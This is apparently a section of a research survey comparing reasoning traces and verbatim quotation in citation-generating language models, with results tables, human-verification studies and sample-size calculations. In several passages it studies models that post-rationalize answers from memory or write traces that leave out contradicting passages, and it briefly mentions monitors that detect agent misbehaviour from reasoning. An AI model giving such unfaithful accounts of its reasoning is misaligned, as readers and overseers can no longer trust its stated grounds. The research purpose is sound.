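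The effect of difficulty is the finding most likely to carry over to models that cite evidence. A claim that restates one sentence of a passage is easy, so the trace will often have no effect on the answer, but it should matter more when a claim depends on several passages. Having the correct facts in the input may not be enough to help a citing model recover from errors. The multistep arithmetic questions also contained all the right numbers, and Gemma still followed the wrong one 64.5% of the time.

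Young's acknowledgement rates transfer less well to models that cite retrieved passages. A model perhaps ought not to follow a hint from a professor, whereas a citing model is supposed to follow its passages and has a place to credit them. It is likely to leave out the influence of its own memory, which none of the hints represented.

Written plans affected the answers in two citing systems. Deleting questions from Fierro and colleagues' plans changed the answers, and removing CAGE's map lowered its scores. But in both cases the answer model was trained to write from the plan or map, so these results don't show that a free-form trace would have the same influence.

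### A trace as an aid to checking

A trace can be useful even if it had no effect on the answer. Suppose a model gets Venn's age, 50 or 51, from memory and then writes out the subtraction, citing passage [1] for 1932 and passage [2] for 1881. A reader can check both years against the passages and redo the subtraction. If every step holds, the claim is supported, just as a proof is valid even if the mathematician first guessed the theorem. This extends the argument for corroborative citations from the passage to the reasoning.

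The argument is a good one for questions like this, where the trace contains everything the reader needs. Given only the answer "50 or 51 [1][2]", the reader has to work out why it cites two passages and gives two ages. The trace explains both, whether or not the model needed it to reach the answer.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors detect misbehaviour better when they read an agent's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning traces usually make detection easier. However, those monitors looked for misbehaviour, not unsupported claims, and a person checking a citation may not want to read a longer trace.

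The argument is weaker when the trace uses only some of the evidence. A model that has already reached an answer can write a sound argument from the passages that support that answer and leave out one that doesn't, and every step would still pass the reader's check. If a further passage dated the opening of Venn's bridge to 1934, a trace that used only [1] and [2] would omit the disagreement, and the reader would have to go through all the retrieved passages to find it.

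A correct trace also doesn't show how the model will behave next time. If the model took Venn's age from memory, it may still answer "50 or 51" after someone corrects the year in passage [1], and write a new justification for that answer.

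## Comparing reasoning with copying

Researchers have mostly tested reasoning and copying in separate experiments, with different models, passages and training data. Direct comparisons are rare partly because few systems show their evidence as quotations. In their survey, Schreieder and colleagues found only one paper in which the model cites sources by quoting them directly in its answer.

### What a fair comparison needs

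A fair test would take one base model and prompt or train it in three ways:

- **Neither:** the model writes its cited answer straight away.
- **Quoting:** it copies the sentences it needs, with their passage numbers, and then answers.
- **Reasoning:** it writes the steps from the passages to the answer in its own words, and then answers.

A fourth version that quotes and then reasons would show whether the two methods work better together.

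The versions should differ only in what the model writes before it answers. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) shows how to do this with prompts. Its task is to decide whether a contract entails a statement, and its two prompts are identical up to the output format, except for one paragraph requesting word-for-word evidence. A comparison of trained models would also need to use the same training questions and the same teacher for each version.

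Every version should see the same passages in the same order, and that order should vary between questions. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) gave models an average of five documents for each biomedical question, and 81.8% of the citations were to the first two.

The same experiments show that comparing reasoning with a weak quoting method could easily exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to quote evidence for ambiguous factual questions, and the researchers scored how closely its quotations matched the right text. It scored 12.8 with only a prompt, 55.1 when a program restricted it to words from the document, and 61.9 when it wrote freely and a program replaced each inexact quotation with the closest text in the document. But Gemma 3 12B did better with the prompt alone on the biomedical questions,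 so researchers should try several quoting methods and compare the best one with reasoning.

Computation is harder to equalize, since a model does more of it when writing a long reasoning trace than when copying a short quotation. One solution is to run each version with several limits on output length and compare them at equal lengths. The experimenter also has to check that the version that is supposed to neither reason nor copy isn't reasoning anyway.

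An evaluation should report results separately for questions that one passage can answer and questions that need several. Sorting the questions in advance is better than sorting the claims afterwards, because a quoting model may avoid claims that combine passages. If it states both years but leaves out Venn's age, all its claims will have support, but it won't have answered the question.

Finally, the test should measure both support and faithfulness. Human judges should check a sample of the support scores, in case the automatic judge is too strict about claims that combine passages. To test faithfulness, the experimenter can change the year in passage [1] and see whether the year in the answer changes to match. Each version must regenerate its quotations or reasoning after the change, since the old text would still contain the original year.

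### CAGE against FRONT

The closest published comparison is between CAGE, which maps passages to claims before answering, and FRONT, which copies quotations first. The table gives Yan and colleagues' results for Qwen 2.5 7B. It also includes Trust-Align, which trains a model to prefer well-cited answers but doesn't have it write quotations or a map.

| Question set and method | Answer correctness | Correct refusal | Citation quality | Trust-Score |
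|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions, FRONT | 64.58 | 60.08 | 58.27 | 60.98 |
| Ambiguous questions, Trust-Align | 55.04 | 66.22 | 83.57 | 68.28 |
| Ambiguous questions, CAGE | 60.98 | 70.09 | 85.32 | 72.12 |
| ExpertQA, FRONT | 32.41 | 55.56 | 67.35 | 51.77 |
| ExpertQA, Trust-Align | 25.57 | 69.16 | 62.70 | 52.48 |
| ExpertQA, CAGE | 33.14 | 71.61 | 80.04 | 61.60 |
| "How" and "why" questions, FRONT | 28.27 | 54.14 | 56.61 | 46.34 |
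| "How" and "why" questions, Trust-Align | 24.30 | 63.79 | 47.02 | 45.04 |
| "How" and "why" questions, CAGE | 31.32 | 61.31 | 53.44 | 48.70 |

CAGE had a higher average Trust-Score than FRONT, 60.81 against 53.03. On average, it led by 12.2 points in citation quality and 11.1 in correct refusal, but by only 0.1 in answer correctness. FRONT gave more correct answers to the ambiguous questions and had better citations on the "how" and "why" questions.

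About three-quarters of CAGE's lead in citation quality comes from the ambiguous questions. Trust-Align cited almost as well as CAGE on those questions without a map, and even the untrained model scored 75.46 when prompted with examples. CAGE's lead there therefore reflects a problem with FRONT more than a benefit of mapping.

The ExpertQA result is better evidence for the map, because CAGE leads both other methods there by a wide margin and none of its training questions came from that set. Some did come from the training set for the ambiguous questions.

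CAGE also used a second model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, to draw its maps. When Yan and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B for both the map and the answer, the average Trust-Score fell to 56.50. Preference training raised it to 60.09, which is the fairer figure to compare with FRONT because FRONT also uses preference training. The larger model therefore explains little of CAGE's overall lead. However, the 7B version with preference training scored only 49.45 for citation quality on the "how" and "why" questions, well below FRONT's 56.61.

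Yan and colleagues also took FRONT's scores from an earlier paper instead of running it again. GPT-5.5 wrote CAGE's training examples, while the original FRONT data came from ChatGPT. CAGE's training data included questions that the passages couldn't answer, whereas FRONT's included only informative answers. This probably explains much of the difference in refusals.

The comparison doesn't distinguish claims based on one passage from claims that combine several, or test whether the models relied on the passages they cited. CAGE also isn't a clear case of reasoning, because its map records which passages support a claim but not necessarily the argument that connects them.

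### Copying and restating with the same model

Berchansky and colleagues compared traces of copied phrases with traces in the model's own words under conditions that were closer to equal, although with older models. The table shows citation quality when the model cited passages after each sentence.

| Model and question set | No trace | Copied phrases | Model's own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, QuoteSum | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
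| Mistral 7B, QuoteSum | 72.7 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| Flan-T5 XXL, QuoteSum | 71.4 | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MS MARCO | 66.1 | 67.8 | 69.1 |
| Flan-T5 XXL, MS MARCO | 67.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

Restating the evidence before answering did better than copying it in all five rows, though the difference was large only for Flan-T5 on QuoteSum. When the answer had to mark copied phrases, copying first did better in four of the five cases. So which method works better depends partly on the kind of citation the answer will contain.

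Neither kind of trace combines facts from different passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing out a subtraction or a comparison would improve citations further.

### What helps human readers

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared finished answers instead of traces. GPT-4 first wrote an answer made mostly of quotations, then rewrote it once as a paraphrase that kept all the information and once as a shorter answer that could leave things out and draw conclusions. All three versions used the same quotations. The study covered 480 questions and had 31 annotators.

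Quotations were the easiest to check. Paraphrasing them raised the time needed to verify a sentence by more than 40%. Quotations were also very accurate, with only three faulty citations in a sample of 1,383, all taken out of context. The answers that drew conclusions had 23 faulty citations in 998, most often because the answer was more specific than its source.

But quotations often failed to answer questions that combine facts. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave only each director's nationality, while the version that drew a conclusion began with "No". Of the 153 quoted answers examined for questions of this kind, 40 got less than the top rating for usefulness, and about half of those 40 listed the facts without the conclusion. For ordinary search queries, only 10% of the answers below the top rating had this problem.

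This supports letting a model draw conclusions, but it doesn't show that a written trace is necessary, since GPT-4 drew its conclusions while rewriting the quotations.

Other studies suggest that explanations can make readers less careful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied whether people saw an explanation, sources, both or neither. When the model's answer was wrong, participants' accuracy was:

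- 31.8% with sources only
- 23.1% with an explanation and sources
- 21.8% with neither
- 17.2% with an explanation only

Adding an explanation lowered accuracy whether or not people had sources. Sources helped, but people who had them also spent significantly more time on the task.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when people checked facts that a model had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. The group with paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as the group with the whole article, but the group with explanations missed more errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that over-reliance on explanations was worse for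 complex answers, which are also the ones that most need explaining.

However, Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, but most of what readers saw was post-rationalization by design. A trace written before the answer might mislead readers less if they could check every step.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested written reasoning more directly by asking 63 students to judge whether a model had answered arithmetic and reading questions correctly. All the students saw the model's reasoning, but some also saw coloured highlights that linked facts in the reasoning to the same facts in the question.

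| Reasoning shown | Average time | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62.38 seconds | 78.82% | 72.21% |
| With highlights | 47.26 seconds | 84.48% | 54.83% |

Highlights made people faster and more trusting. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, readers catch fewer of the model's mistakes, and catching mistakes is usually the reason for checking. The highlights marked facts in the question, so the effect could differ for citations to retrieved passages.

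Readers use evidence when it is easy to reach. In Warren's *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judging factual claims could click to reveal two passages. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of the participants opened both passages for every claim. But people opened them less often when they had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed weak or flawed. A system that gives reasons should therefore show its quotations rather than hide them behind a link.

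### How many claims a test needs

An experiment on faithfulness needs to be large, because post-rationalization is fairly uncommon. Suppose that reasoning lowers the rate in the planting test from 14%, as Khan and Bhuyan found for the base model on Natural Questions, to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent claims needed for each version of the model is

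n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.14 − 0.09)² ≈ 635

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The next bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Halving the difference would therefore roughly quadruple the number of claims needed.

Claims from the same answer are not independent, because a model that remembers one fact about a bridge probably remembers others. If each question gives m claims and the correlation between them is r, the experimenter has to multiply n by

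1 + (m − 1) × r

With four claims per question and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. Each version then needs about 1,016 claims, from 254 questions.

Several other things raise the number:

- The planting test works only if the model repeats its claim after the change. At the rate of 63–70% in Wallat and colleagues' test, 635 usable claims require about 900 to 1,000 attempts.
- Comparing all three versions with one another means making three comparisons. A standard correction for the extra chances of a false alarm raises 635 to about 850.
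- Single-passage claims and combined claims each need a full sample if the experiment is to detect a difference of this size in both.

Asking every version the same questions can reduce the number somewhat, because it removes the variation caused by some questions being easier than others.

### Costs

Quoting and reasoning both make a model write more text, but they can also save readers time. The table collects measurements from this section and earlier ones. They come from different systems and tasks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

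| Change | What it affects | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT writes a full trace instead of an answer alone | Output length | 11 → 145 tokens |
| Think&Cite repeats its search 30 times instead of 10 | Time to answer | 67 → 96 seconds |
| Attribute First cites copied spans instead of whole documents | Checking time | 59 → 35 seconds |
| An answer draws conclusions instead of quoting | Answer length | 57 → 33 words |
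| An answer paraphrases instead of quoting | Checking time per sentence | More than 40% longer |

A short trace adds little delay. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, CRAFT's extra 134 tokens delay the answer by 1.3 seconds. If a method with that delay also saved 24 seconds of checking, as copied spans did, it would save time overall once readers checked more than about one answer in 18. A search like Think&Cite's is much harder to justify when someone is waiting for the answer. CAGE runs two models one after the other, so its delay depends on both, but Yan and colleagues report no running times.

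A conclusion takes longer to verify than a quotation, but an answer of 33 words has fewer sentences to verify than one of 57. Drawing conclusions may therefore add less to readers' total checking time than the time per sentence implies.

### Choosing quotation, reasoning or both

Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation when mistakes are costly and the sources already say what the reader needs, as when a lawyer searches case files. They recommend paraphrase or inference when mistakes are costly but the material needs reworking, as when a patient wants a medical record in plain language. The same distinction can guide a system that answers many kinds of questions:

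1. Look for one passage that states the answer. If there is one, quote it, including enough context to show whom or what it is about.
2. If there isn't, list the facts that the answer needs and quote a passage for each. If a fact is missing, give a less exact answer or decline.
3. Write the steps that connect the quotations, with one inference in each step. Use a program to check any arithmetic.
4. If the reader needs simpler wording, paraphrase, but keep the quotations visible.
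5. If few readers will check the answer, or if the sources may change, run the model again without the cited passages to see whether the answer depended on them.

An automatic judge can do the check in step 1. If it rejects a good quotation, the system only writes some unnecessary reasoning. Accepting a bad quotation, such as one giving the opening date of the other Harlow Bridge, is worse, so the quotation has to identify the bridge.

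The question "When was Ada Venn born?" needs only step 1. A sentence in passage [2] states the year, so the system can quote that sentence. A reasoning trace would take longer to generate and give the reader nothing more to check.

No passage states how old Venn was when her bridge opened, so that question needs both quotation and reasoning. The system quotes passages [1] and [2] and writes out the step that connects them:

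> Venn was 50 or 51 when the bridge opened [1][2]. "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932." [1] "Its designer, Ada Venn, was born in 1881." [2] That makes her 51 (1932 − 1881), or 50 if the bridge opened before her birthday that year.

A reader can check the answer "50 or 51" by reading two short sentences and doing one subtraction. If the model still gives that answer after the system removes both passages, the system should keep the citations and add a note that the model could also answer without the passages.
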